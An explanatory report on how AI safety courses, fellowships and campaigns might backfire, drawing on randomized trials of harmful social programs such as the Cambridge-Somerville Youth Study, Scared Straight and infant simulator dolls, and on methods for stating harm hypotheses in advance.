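# How AI safety programs can tell whether their outreach, training and advocacy do harm

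## What backfire means for AI safety programs

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and campaigning that aims to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence, including the risk that people lose control of very capable systems. Many organizations in the field do little research and instead teach courses, pay newcomers to do research under a mentor, give career advice, support student groups or campaign for regulation. Apart from the campaigns, most of this is field-building, meaning work to enlarge or improve a field. Both field-building and campaigns could cause some of the harm they are meant to prevent. For example, a course might train people who go on to build more powerful AI, or a campaign might turn politicians against the rules it promotes.

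### The programs and their money

BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge and now teaches free online courses on AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. More than 10,000 people have taken them, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, and the organization has 20 staff and has raised $71 million. MATS is a ten-week research fellowship that places about 120 people per cohort with mentors, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of its alumni survey. Its call for applicants, *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, offered $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing, and announced a move to three cohorts a year. The campaign group ControlAI argues in *Superintelligent AI* for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people. The career service 80,000 Hours does some of each kind of work. It advises people on jobs in the field,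 and its newsletter *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026) told readers who cannot change careers that the general public probably has more power over the outcome than the AI companies do.

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which spends mainly the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of grantmakers, lists Longview Philanthropy at about $200 million for 2026 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund at $64 million. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported that safety groups and individual donors had also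 spent $48 million on US races in the current election cycle. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls grassroots groups very underfunded compared with the rest of the field.

These are large sums for a small field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field grew from 400 full-time equivalent workers in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. BlueDot alone has taught about nine times the 2025 number. Even allowing for growth since then and for students who came for biosecurity, most of its former students must be doing something else, and what they are doing matters for judging whether the courses help.

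### Four cases that people confuse

Judged by its own aims, a program backfires when it moves the outcome it targets in the wrong direction or causes side effects that outweigh its benefits. Doctors call harm caused by treatment "iatrogenic", and researchers who study social programs use the same word for cases like the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, an American mentoring program. Participants praised the program but fared worse than the boys who were left out of it.

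Suppose a fellowship takes 100 people a year. It wants more people in safety work, which mainly aims to reduce risks from AI systems, and would rather not add people to capabilities work, which mainly makes AI systems more powerful. If all 100 end up where they would have gone anyway, the fellowship has no effect. It has spent money that could have paid for something better, but it has not made AI more dangerous.

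Suppose the fellowship puts 20 additional people into safety work and 2 additional people into capabilities work. If the 20 reduce risk by more than the 2 raise it, the harm is a side effect smaller than the benefit, and pointing to the 2 does not show that the fellowship backfired. If it instead puts 3 additional people into safety work and 15 into capabilities work, it has probably done net harm, but that depends on how much safety work it takes to make up for one capabilities researcher, and people who share all of the program's aims can disagree about that.

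The claim that the field as a whole does net harm is much larger. It means the world would face less danger from AI if none of the courses, research groups and campaigns had ever existed. One harmful fellowship is not enough evidence for this, and a particular fellowship can still do harm even if the field has done good overall.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne have argued for something close to the larger claim, without using data. They assume that AI systems will fail at some point, that a more powerful system does more damage when it fails, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail. If all three are true, safety efforts make the expected outcome worse. The argument depends heavily on the first assumption, because the conclusion no longer follows if careful work can keep a very powerful system from failing at all.

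### One trainee, and what would have happened otherwise

A physics graduate might complete a fellowship in 2026 and by 2028 be making models more powerful at an AI company. Whether the fellowship did harm depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it. If she would have gone into finance, the fellowship has added a person to capabilities work. If the same company would have hired her straight out of university, the fellowship has at most delayed her. If she would have found a safety job by another route, the field has also lost a safety researcher. Her CV would look the same in all three cases. A full answer would also consider whether the company would otherwise have filled her post with someone just as good.

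Nobody can observe what a person would have done without a program, and people's own accounts of it are informed guesses. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker on the Coefficient Giving team that funds field-building, contains several. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street before choosing a year of safety internships. He lists a call with 80,000 Hours among his influences. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, thinks he would probably have entered the field anyway, but that a grant and a fellowship got him there much faster. Marius Hobbhahn is certain that Apollo Research, the safety organization he runs, would not exist without MATS. The grantmaker admits to cherry-picking the stories.

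Surveys have a similar weakness. In 2023 the same team asked 329 people what had shaped their careers, and 60% listed a program the team funded among their top four influences. But the team had looked for people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, work it considered valuable, and it found some of them through the programs themselves. Someone who took a course and then worked on speeding up AI was less likely to receive the questionnaire, so the survey was poorly suited to detecting harm. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. That figure doesn't show how many of them would be doing so without MATS, or what the other quarter are doing.

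### Why random assignment helps

An obvious remedy is to compare the people a program admitted with the people it turned away. The trouble is that the program chose the applicants who looked most able and most committed, and those people would have had different careers in any case. A little notation makes the problem exact. For each applicant, let Y(1) be the outcome with the fellowship and Y(0) the outcome without it. The effect on that applicant is Y(1) − Y(0), and only one of the two ever happens. Comparing the groups gives:

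average Y(1) of the admitted − average Y(0) of the rejected
= average effect on the admitted + [average Y(0) of the admitted − average Y(0) of the rejected]

The term in square brackets is selection bias, the gap that would exist between the groups if the fellowship did nothing. It can be positive or negative, and evaluators cannot determine its size from the data on careers.

Random assignment removes it. Suppose the fellowship has 100 places and 200 applicants who are good enough, so it draws lots. The applicants who get in and those who don't will be alike on average in talent, ambition, prior plans and everything else, including traits that nobody thought to measure, so the bracketed term is zero on average. If the groups' careers later differ by more than chance would explain, the fellowship caused the difference.

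A confidence interval shows how much chance could explain. Suppose that three years later 30 of the 100 admitted applicants do capabilities work, against 20 of the 100 who lost the draw. The estimated effect is an increase of 10 percentage points. For two proportions p₁ and p₂ in groups of size n₁ and n₂, the usual 95% interval is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

which here runs from about −2 to +22 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. This one includes zero, so the trial has not shown that the fellowship pushes people into capabilities work. It has not shown the fellowship to be harmless either, because an increase of 20 points fits the data about as well as no increase at all. Readers often take a result of this kind as an all-clear, and that is a mistake.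 With 1,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to between 6 and 14 points, and the harm would be hard to deny. At three cohorts of 120 a year, MATS would need almost three years to admit 1,000 fellows.

Random assignment works when there are many people to assign, such as applicants to a course or voters who might see an advertisement. It can't measure the effect of the field as a whole, because there is no second world without AI safety organizations to compare with ours. Claims about the whole field therefore have to rely on judgment more than claims about a single course need to.

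### The suspected routes to harm

In June 2026 Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, set out the main worries on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Elias Schmied knew of no good general list and so wrote one. Six routes from it are ones that a program could hope to check against evidence:

- Trainees enter capabilities work, with skills and contacts that a safety program gave them.
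- People from the field found AI companies. Schmied notes that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.
- Safety research helps capabilities. People have raised this worry about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.
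- Messages about AI risk repel people who might otherwise have agreed.
- Campaigns provoke a political backlash, or make AI a partisan issue.
- Safety work creates false reassurance, and companies or governments press on when they should have held back.

*Recent discussions of backfire risks in AI safety*, a collection of quotations, contains two versions of the concern about false reassurance. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, worries that alignment research could make people think the problem is closer to solved than it is, so that they move on to other things. The writer Wei Dai argues that even sound, successful research can do harm, because company leaders and officials hold a system back while they can see something wrong with it. Once researchers fix the visible problem, the system is released sooner, which leaves less time to work on problems that leaders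 cannot see or do not understand.

Campaigns can also do harm without putting anyone off. Guardrails Alliance, a safety group with backing from tech workers, opposes some Democratic candidates. Curi reports that other Democrats fear this could help elect Republicans who are less inclined to regulate AI.

Schmied's list goes beyond the six to include the possibilities that a takeover by humans would be worse than a takeover by AI, that future AI systems may matter morally, and that attempts to control them could make them hostile. These may be the most important items on the list, but following up with trainees or voters would not settle them.

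Schmied thinks it "maybe 60%" likely that the field has been net positive so far, but adds that this view is not properly considered and could easily shift. The estimate is a hunch about the field as a whole, so it is little help in judging any particular course or campaign. Other insiders have different hunches. Karnofsky, in a remark that Schmied quotes, puts the odds at worse than 51 to 49 but is still excited to work on AI safety. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, written by a grantmaker whose job is to fund such work, offers the guess that the wider effort to reduce global catastrophic risks has been very positive, even after counting the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and donor whom a US jury convicted of fraud. The same post concedes, however, that field-building can misrepresent ideas, alienate potential sympathizers and empower the wrong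 people.

At least one funder has begun to ask for outside opinions. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's organizers invited nine organizations to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of good and bad effects was disputed, according to Manifund. The panel's advice is not binding.

### Whether faster AI is a harm at all

Safety programs can send trainees into capabilities work, lead to new AI companies and produce research that helps capabilities. These outcomes count as harm mainly on the view that faster AI progress is bad. The argument for that view is that researchers need years to learn how to make powerful systems safe, governments need years to write rules, and faster progress gives both less time. Someone can accept this argument and still expect AI to do enormous good once it is safe.

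Many people do not accept it. Jamie Harris, in a comment on Schmied's post, pointed out that AI might be very useful, and that the dangers might never become real or might be easy to overcome. In that case safety work has delayed the benefits, perhaps reduced the chance of ever getting them (if a pause turned into a ban, for instance), and drawn talent and money away from better uses. Delay could do serious harm, because an AI system that speeds up vaccine development is worth far more before the next pandemic than after it.

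This view also has political backing. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political committee that set out to discourage AI regulation with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), the committee's funders believe that AI means abundance and that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China. They stand to make money from fast progress, which is a reason to check their claims but not to dismiss them.

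Schmied replied to Harris that a delay in the benefits is unimportant from a longtermist perspective, which gives great weight to the very long-run future. Schmied also argued that permanent stagnation is unlikely because factions that want growth would eventually win out. Harris agreed that the objections look weaker from a longtermist perspective, but held that the lost benefits might still be a significant harm. Much of their disagreement is about how to weigh people alive now against a very long future, a question that evaluating a training program won't answer.

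People who fear AI have a version of this dispute too. Some care more about which company leads than about how fast it moves, because a slowdown that only cautious companies observed would let less cautious ones take the lead. Schmied considered this worry but left it off the main list, partly because Anthropic has since taken the lead. People who share the worry might welcome a trainee joining the capabilities team of a careful company.

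An evaluator can count the trainees who enter capabilities work and let readers decide whether the number is bad news. Readers don't have to make that judgment when a message repels its audience or a campaign provokes political backlash, because these outcomes work against the program's own goals. If a campaign for regulation makes regulation less likely, it has backfired, and even opponents of regulation can agree that it has.

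## Trials that found social programs doing harm

Criminologists and public health researchers have tested social programs for young people in randomized trials, and in a few of them the participants ended up worse off than those who did not take part. Three well-known cases are a mentoring program for boys in Massachusetts, prison visits meant to frighten American teenagers out of crime, and lifelike dolls meant to discourage early motherhood among Australian girls. These cases are well known because researchers found harm, so they don't show how common harm is. The evidence is also much stronger in some of them than in others.

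### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician who taught clinical medicine and social ethics at Harvard, thought that attempts to reform young offenders came too late and achieved little. He wanted to give each boy an adult friend before the boy broke the law. In 1935 he founded the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, the first randomized experiment in criminology, to test whether this worked.

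*Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study was set up. Schools, churches, welfare agencies and the police referred 1,953 boys, and the staff kept 650 of them, aged 5 to 13, from working-class areas of the two neighboring cities. They included about as many boys whom teachers rated "average" as boys rated "difficult", so that taking part would not mark anyone as a future criminal. Psychologists rated every boy on 142 traits, from physical health to discipline at home, and used the ratings to form 325 pairs of similar boys. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counselor. The staff departed from this procedure by putting brothers in the same group, which affected 40 boys, and by matching eight boys only after the program had started.

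The counselors worked from June 1939 to December 1945. They saw each boy about twice a month, for five and a half years on average, and helped his family too. *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (McCord, 1981) reports that more than half of the boys were tutored, over 100 received medical or psychiatric attention, and almost half went to summer camp. The project gave the control boys no help.

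Wartime shortages forced the staff to cut the program to 253 boys in 1942, and whenever they dropped a boy, they also dropped his matched partner in the control group. They preferred to keep boys who cooperated with their counselors, which should have made the program look better than it was, since nobody picked the control boys for being cooperative. But the staff also considered how much effort they had already put into a boy, and it is hard to know which way that biased the results.

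Edwin Powers, the program's director, and Helen Witmer searched court records in 1948 and found no effect on crime. Joan McCord and William McCord searched again in 1956, when the participants were 22 to 30 years old, and found no effect either. Joan McCord's son recalled in Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts* that she still expected to find benefits once she had computers to analyze the data.

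Between 1975 and 1979 McCord and her assistants located 494 of the 506 men. They looked for criminal convictions, death certificates and records of treatment for alcoholism and mental illness, sent questionnaires and held interviews. McCord insisted on documents. One family told an assistant that their relative had died in Canada, but the assistant found and interviewed him in Cambridge. He explained that his family had disowned him when he went to prison.

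The table gives the main counts from the three follow-ups. The 1948 and 1956 figures come from Welsh and colleagues. For the 1970s, the crime counts come from Ring's *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995), which describes McCord's 1978 paper, and the percentages in the last row come from McCord's 1981 paper. The 1948 figures cover all 325 original pairs. The researchers counted crime differently each time, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

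| Follow-up | Outcome | Program group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Boys who had appeared in court | 96 | 92 |
| 1948 | Offenses charged | 264 | 216 |
| 1956 | Men convicted of a serious crime | 107 | 95 |
| 1956 | Total convictions | 315 | 344 |
| 1970s | Men with a juvenile record | 72 | 67 |
| 1970s | Men involved in serious adult crime | 49 | 42 |
| 1970s | Men with only minor adult offenses | 119 | 126 |
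| 1970s | Men with any "undesirable outcome" | 42% | 32% |

An undesirable outcome meant a conviction for a serious crime, death before age 35, or a diagnosis of alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. If we take about 240 men in each group and ignore the pairing, the 95% interval for the 10-point gap is about 1 to 19 points. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the harm could have been slight or very large. The men from the program also had less prestigious jobs, liked their work less and had more stress-related illness. McCord told an interviewer in 1996 that the result was "so surprising that I began from scratch a second time".

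Most of the men were unaware of the harm. About two thirds of those who had been in the program felt that it had helped them, Ring reports, and most remembered their counselors fondly. McCord's papers show that she got hostile phone calls and that people yelled at her in public, according to Northeastern University's *This researcher faced pushback*.

### How well the finding has held up

The crime figures alone prove little, because chance could easily have produced a difference of seven men in serious adult crime. McCord did find a significant difference in repeat offending, but among men who had at least one conviction. The program could have affected which men were convicted, so the coin toss alone did not determine the groups being compared. Her son also recalls that the boys who spent longest in the program did worst, but no coin toss decided how long a boy stayed, and counselors may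 have persisted with the boys who worried them most.

Some of the objections concern the pairs. In a conference paper on reanalyzing the data, Zimmerman, Welsh and Zane point out that McCord kept men in the analysis even when she could not find their partners. This would bias the comparison if the missing men differed between the groups. In the 1978 analysis, however, only 12 program men and 14 control men were missing, too few and too evenly split to bias it much. McCord's 1981 analysis used 241 complete pairs, according to the cohort profile.

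A more serious objection is that the control boys may have had a slightly better start. The criminologist Denise Gottfredson found in the original data that the control group looked better on 19 of 20 variables, although each difference was small. Traits like these tend to go together, so 19 out of 20 is weaker evidence against the study than it first appears. In one of the larger differences, 31% of the program boys had an absent father and a mother at home, against 23% of the control boys. If an absent father raised a boy's chance of a bad outcome by 30 points, which would be a large effect, this 8-point difference would account for about 2.4 points of the 10-point gap in outcomes. Unlucky coin tosses could explain part of McCord's result, but it would take several such imbalances together to explain all of it.

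In the latest follow-up, *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years* (2019), Welsh, Zane and colleagues searched death records up to the end of 2017, by which time 446 of the men had died. In the 235 pairs where they could trace both partners, 220 program men and 210 control men had died. The relative risk (the program men's death rate divided by the control men's) was 1.05, with a 95% interval from 0.99 to 1.11. The difference is not statistically significant, and Welsh and colleagues took this as a sign that the harm seen in middle age had not persisted.

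That ratio is an insensitive measure, though, because it has to be close to 1 once nearly everyone in both groups has died, whatever happened earlier. With 210 of 235 control men dead, it could not have exceeded 1.12 even if every program man had died. The hazard ratio is a better measure because it compares the rate of dying among men still alive at each point in time. Welsh and colleagues estimated it at 1.18, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.41, so the program men may have died at about the same rate as the control men or at a rate as much as 41% higher. The median age at death was 69 in the program group and 70 in the control group.

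The new data weaken McCord's claim about early death. Only 18 program men and 14 control men died before they were 40, so the difference she saw in deaths before 35 must have rested on a handful of people. The data have no bearing on drinking, mental illness or unsatisfying work. In 2022 the team was still studying the men's criminal records into old age. David Farrington and David Hawkins, commenting on the 2019 results, suggested that the original harm may have been rather weak, which seems fair. There is good evidence that five years of generous help failed to keep these boys out of trouble, and reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that it had made some of them worse off by middle age.

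McCord could detect the harm because the study had a control group. Without one, she would have known only that 42% of the boys from a program for poor neighborhoods had some kind of bad outcome. Most people would have blamed the neighborhoods, and many would have assumed that the figure would have been higher without the counselors.

### Prison visits and the odds of reoffending

In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey started a program called Scared Straight, in which they gave aggressive talks to teenagers who had broken the law or seemed likely to. They described life in prison, often with exaggerated stories of rape and murder, to try to frighten the teenagers out of crime. A 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed out of trouble for three months after their visit. More than 30 other jurisdictions copied the idea (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino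 and colleagues, 2013, *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*). It was also very cheap, with one program in Maryland costing less than a dollar per participant.

The 94% figure doesn't show whether the prison visit helped, because it doesn't tell us how many of the teenagers would have stayed out of trouble without it. Many teenagers with a record go three months without another arrest. If 94% of similar teenagers who never visited the prison would also have stayed out of trouble, the visit had no effect, and if 98% would have, it did harm. A sequel broadcast in 1999 made the same mistake, citing 10 successes out of 12.

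Researchers had been running trials with control groups since the 1960s. Petrosino and colleagues found nine, conducted in eight US states between 1967 and 1992, with 946 young people, almost all of them male. The researchers had assigned participants to a prison visit or to no program at random, or by a near-random method such as taking every other name. Seven trials gave usable figures from official records on how many in each group had offended after the visit. *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* (2013), the edition of the review in the Cochrane Library, a collection of evidence reviews, combines the seven and finds that the odds of offending were 1.68 times as high in the groups assigned to a visit as in the control groups.

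Odds are the number of people to whom something happens divided by the number to whom it does not. Suppose 30 of every 100 teenagers in a control group reoffend. Their odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.68 gives odds of 0.72 for those who visited the prison, which corresponds to 42 reoffenders in every 100, 12 more than in the control group. That is a 40% increase, not the 68% that an odds ratio of 1.68 is often taken to mean. The size of the increase depends on how many would have reoffended without the visit.

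Petrosino and colleagues then checked whether the result depended on their choices. They calculated it once assuming that all the programs had the same effect and once allowing the effects to differ. They also left out one trial with inadequate randomization and one that had lost track of many participants.

| Trials included | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All seven, assuming one common effect | 1.68 | 1.20 to 2.36 |
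| All seven, allowing different effects | 1.72 | 1.13 to 2.62 |
| Without the inadequately randomized trial | 1.47 | 1.03 to 2.11 |
| Without the trial that lost many participants | 1.96 | 1.25 to 3.08 |
| Without either trial | 1.68 | 1.10 to 2.58 |

Every interval lies above 1, the odds ratio that would mean no effect. The lowest limit is only 1.03, so anyone who distrusts one or two more of the trials could reasonably doubt the harm, but would find it much harder to argue from these data that the visits worked.

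Pooling mattered because most of the trials were small. The nine trials had 946 participants, an average of about 50 per group. With groups of that size, a rise in reoffending from 30% to 42% has a 95% confidence interval of about −7 to +31 percentage points, so a researcher running one such trial would most likely have reported no significant effect.

There are some reasons for caution about this finding. Two members of the review team had already published an article reporting harm, which they declared as a potential conflict of interest. The trials are all old, and the programs varied. In some, prisoners shouted at their visitors, while in others they held more educational discussions. The pooled figure covers only the first measurement after the visit, so it doesn't show how long the harm lasted. These are not reasons to run the visits, but a milder program run today might have a smaller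 effect, or none.

Scared Straight programs continued despite the evidence against them. A trial of the original New Jersey program, published in 1982, found that participants were more likely to be arrested than the control group. In 1997 a University of Maryland review of more than 500 crime prevention evaluations listed Scared Straight among the programs that do not work, and the US Surgeon General agreed in 2001. Two years later the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring Chicago's public schools to set up a program of prison tours for pupils at risk of committing crimes. When Petrosino and colleagues updated their review in 2012, the producer of the original film had a new series, *Beyond Scared Straight*, which had become the highest-rated program in the history of the cable channel A&E. Norway, Germany, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom had also tried their own versions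 of the prison visits.

Supporters also kept quoting success rates that, like the 1979 figure, had no comparison group. One American organization locked teenagers in a cell for over an hour with people on parole and claimed that only 10 of 300 teenagers had since been rearrested.

### Dolls that cry at night

The infant simulator is a doll that weighs about three kilograms and mimics the sleeping and feeding pattern of a six-week-old baby. It cries until someone feeds, changes or rocks it. Schools in more than 20 countries have used such dolls to show teenagers how hard parenthood is. In Perth, Western Australia, health services built a six-day program around them. Girls aged 13 to 15 had four small-group lessons with a school nurse, watched interviews with teenage mothers, filled in a workbook on contraception and health, and took a doll home for the weekend.

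A 1997 pilot with 300 teenagers considered at high risk had gone well. Brinkman, Johnson and colleagues (2010) reported in *Study protocol for the evaluation of an Infant Simulator based program* that, both one week and three months afterwards, participants were enthusiastic, remembered what they had learned and leaned towards delaying pregnancy. Parents, teachers and doctors also liked the program. But nobody had published a study of whether infant simulator dolls reduced pregnancies in the long run.

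Brinkman and colleagues ran a randomized trial in 57 schools. They randomized whole schools because students in the pilot studies had reportedly held sleepovers with the program's dolls, so a control group in the same school might have been exposed to the program too. Between 2003 and 2006 they enrolled 1,267 girls in the program schools and 1,567 in the control schools, who had ordinary health lessons. They then followed the girls to age 20 through hospital and abortion clinic records.

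In the program group, 17% became pregnant, compared with 11% of the controls. If the groups had been alike at the start and the program had no effect, a gap that large would arise about 4 times in 10,000.

But the groups were not alike at the start. Bolzern, Mitchell and Torgerson (2019), in *Baseline testing in cluster randomised controlled trials*, point out that the researchers randomized the schools before asking girls to join, so each girl knew whether she was signing up for a weekend with a doll or only for questionnaires and access to her medical records. In the program schools 58% of those asked took part, compared with 45% in the control schools by the protocol's count, or 50% by Bolzern's. The girls who agreed in the control schools more often came from better-off families and lived with both parents, and fewer had ever been responsible for a baby. The trial team had reported these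 differences themselves.

Bolzern and colleagues tested ten such characteristics and found significant differences in six. With proper randomization, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so ten independent tests would produce at least one about 40% of the time. For comparison, they ran more than 20 tests on an acupuncture trial that assigned patients individually, and only one was significant.

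This is the selection bias described earlier for fellowships, and it can occur even in a randomized trial. Random assignment made the schools comparable, but not the volunteers within them. A made-up example shows how large the bias would need to be. Suppose the doll has no effect, and each girl has either a 25% or a 5% chance of a teenage pregnancy. A group that is 60% high-risk will have a pregnancy rate of 17%, and a group that is 30% high-risk will have a rate of 11%. So the program group would need twice the share of high-risk girls to produce the whole gap. That imbalance is large but not absurd, because the program girls volunteered to spend a weekend with a baby doll. Statisticians can adjust for measured differences, such as family background, but not for unmeasured ones, such as how much a girl already wanted a child.

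The researchers could have prevented this by asking all the girls for consent before randomizing the schools, as Bolzern and colleagues suggest. In principle, they could also have compared all the eligible girls, whether or not they took part. That would have diluted the effect, since a 6-point rise among the 58% who took part comes to about 3.5 points across everyone. It was also impractical, because the ethics committees required written consent from each girl and a parent before anyone looked at her records.

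The mistake is common. Bolzern and colleagues cite a review of 23 trials that randomized groups such as schools or clinics. Only four of those trials had recruited participants before randomization. The mistake is also easy to miss. The British health service wrote on its website that the doll trial "had a good study design".

The trial is still a good reason to doubt that the dolls prevent pregnancies. It is much weaker evidence that they cause pregnancies, and that claim deserved more suspicion than it got. A program that causes what it warns against makes a good story, and people who would scrutinize a claim of success may accept a claim of harm because it seems hard-headed. Critics of AI safety programs can make this mistake too.

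### Why participants' praise was a poor guide

Some men told McCord's assistant that they would have gone to prison without their counselors. The men knew they had liked the counselors, but they were guessing about what would have happened without them. Fellowship alumni who credit a program with their careers are making the same kind of guess.

Most participants can also be grateful for a program that does net harm. If 32 of every 100 boys would have had a bad outcome without the program and 42 had one with it, the program must have harmed at least 10. The other 90 may have been unaffected, or better off in ways that don't appear in court or hospital records. Two thirds of the participants could be sincerely grateful, many of them with good reason, and the harm would not be visible in the average rating from a feedback form.

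The organizers of the doll pilot asked about attitudes, which improved, but the Australian researchers had to use hospital and clinic records to learn about pregnancies. Doctors similarly relied on drugs that calmed irregular heartbeats, until a trial called CAST showed that the drugs increased deaths. Official records also have gaps, since court records cover only offenders whom the police caught, but they do not depend on whether participants enjoyed the program or answer a survey. For a training program, the nearest equivalent is a list of everyone who applied, checked years later against where they work.

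It is hard to tell from these trials how long harm takes to appear. Harm from the prison visits showed up at the first check, but researchers who looked at the Cambridge-Somerville boys 3 and 11 years after the program found none. McCord found harm decades later, but she also looked at more outcomes than the earlier researchers had, including mental illness and job satisfaction, so some of the harm may have been there earlier and gone unmeasured. An AI safety program that expects the important decisions about AI within a few years cannot wait for a thirty-year follow-up, but it can check more than one outcome from the start.

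Praise from participants is in one respect even weaker evidence of success for an AI safety program than it was for Cabot's. He wanted to help the boys in his program, so a happy and successful participant was at least part of the goal. A fellowship in AI safety exists mainly to benefit people outside it. A fellow may enjoy it, learn a great deal and get an excellent job, but that job might be making AI systems more powerful.

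## Stating in advance how a program could do harm

Evaluators usually find only the harms they set out to measure. The researchers who searched court records for the Cambridge-Somerville boys in 1948 could have found extra crime, but not extra heart disease. New wells in Bangladesh reduced deaths from diarrhea because people no longer had to drink polluted surface water. But the wells drew groundwater that exposed an estimated 40 million people to harmful concentrations of arsenic (Stratil et al., 2024). An evaluator who counted only deaths from diarrhea would have judged the wells a success.

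Measuring as much as possible helps, but some data have to be collected at the start of a program, since a fellow can't reliably say in 2029 which jobs she admired in 2026. Each extra outcome tested also adds another chance of a false alarm, so a harm that somebody predicted is more convincing than the worst result on a long list. McCord compared the Cambridge-Somerville men on many outcomes, and only some of the results suggested harm. Gottfredson (2010) points out in *Deviancy training* that similar shares of the two groups had died or been treated for alcoholism, and that the groups were alike in life satisfaction and political views.

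An organization can deal with both problems by writing a harm hypothesis, an advance statement of how its program could do harm and what evidence would show it.

### Dark logic models

People who plan social programs often draw up a logic model, a chain of steps from what the staff do to the result they want. Bonell, Jamal and colleagues (2014), in *'Dark logic'*, argued that public health evaluations neglect harmful effects. They proposed that evaluators also draw up a "dark logic model", which traces how the program could lead to harm. A simple way to start is to write down how each step in the original logic model could do harm.

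To work out how a program could do harm, Bonell and colleagues recommend thinking about how people's choices interact with their circumstances, and comparing accounts of similar programs to see where they agree and conflict. They also recommend asking people who know the place how the plan could go wrong. They tried these methods on a youth work program that had unexpectedly appeared to increase teenage pregnancy. This was easier than predicting harm in advance, because they already knew which harm to explain. They intended the resulting models to guide trials rather than replace them, and a plausible explanation of how a program could do harm is not evidence that it does.

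Peer influence shows how the method works. Suppose a program brings teenagers with behavior problems together to practice turning down drugs. The planners expect approval from other teenagers to reinforce the lesson. But the group could also approve of stories about getting high. Psychologists call this "deviancy training". Friends reward talk about breaking rules with laughter and attention, which encourages more of the talk and eventually more rule-breaking.

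### Two experiments on grouping teenagers

In *When interventions harm* (1999), Thomas Dishion, Joan McCord and François Poulin used two experiments to argue that such groups can make teenagers' behavior worse.

The first was the Adolescent Transitions Program in Oregon, for 11- to 14-year-olds whose parents reported several risk factors, such as trouble at school or friends who used drugs. Dishion and Andrews randomly assigned 119 families to four conditions of about 30 families each (*Preventing escalation in problem behaviors with high risk young adolescents*, 1995). Parents met in groups in the first condition, teenagers in the second, and both in the third. Families in the fourth only received materials to study at home. The researchers also recruited 39 families as an extra control group, without random assignment.

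Family conflict fell, but the teenagers who had met in groups already reported more smoking when the program ended. A year later their teachers also reported more problem behavior. *Grouping High-Risk Youths for Prevention May Harm More Than Help* (Williams, 2003) reports that after three years these teenagers reported twice as much tobacco use as the others, and their teachers' reports of delinquency were 75% higher. Dishion told Williams that his team had "hypothesized the opposite". They had wanted to use peer influence to promote abstinence. Videotapes suggested that the damage happened before and after sessions and during breaks, when nobody was leading the group. Poulin, Dishion and Burraston found that teenagers who began with little delinquency were especially affected, perhaps because they had the most to learn from the others.

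The second experiment was the Cambridge-Somerville study. It mostly helped boys individually, but almost half of them also went to summer camp, where they had plenty of unsupervised time together. Dishion, McCord and Poulin compared the campers with their matched partners in the control group. Boys who went once did no worse than their partners, but Gottfredson reports that boys who went more than once were more likely to have a bad outcome, by 10 to 1. This can hardly mean ten times the probability, since about a third of all the control men had bad outcomes. It is probably an odds ratio, or a ratio that counts only the pairs in which one man did badly and the other didn't.

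According to the article's summary, grouping teenagers can reinforce problem behavior "under some circumstances". The American Psychological Association's press release *Group interventions for troubled adolescents* (1999) stated instead that such programs "usually make the problems worse".

### The re-analysis by Weiss and colleagues

Weiss, Caron and colleagues, in *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth* (2005), re-examined both experiments and found much weaker support for the claim of harm. In the Oregon trial, the difference in teacher-reported delinquency was statistically significant after one year but not after two or three. Parents' reports showed no significant harm at one year. Williams wrote that breath tests had confirmed the smoking results, but Dishion told Weiss and colleagues that the breath-test difference, though in the same direction, was not significant.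 The original researchers had also formed their hypothesis after seeing the data they used to support it.

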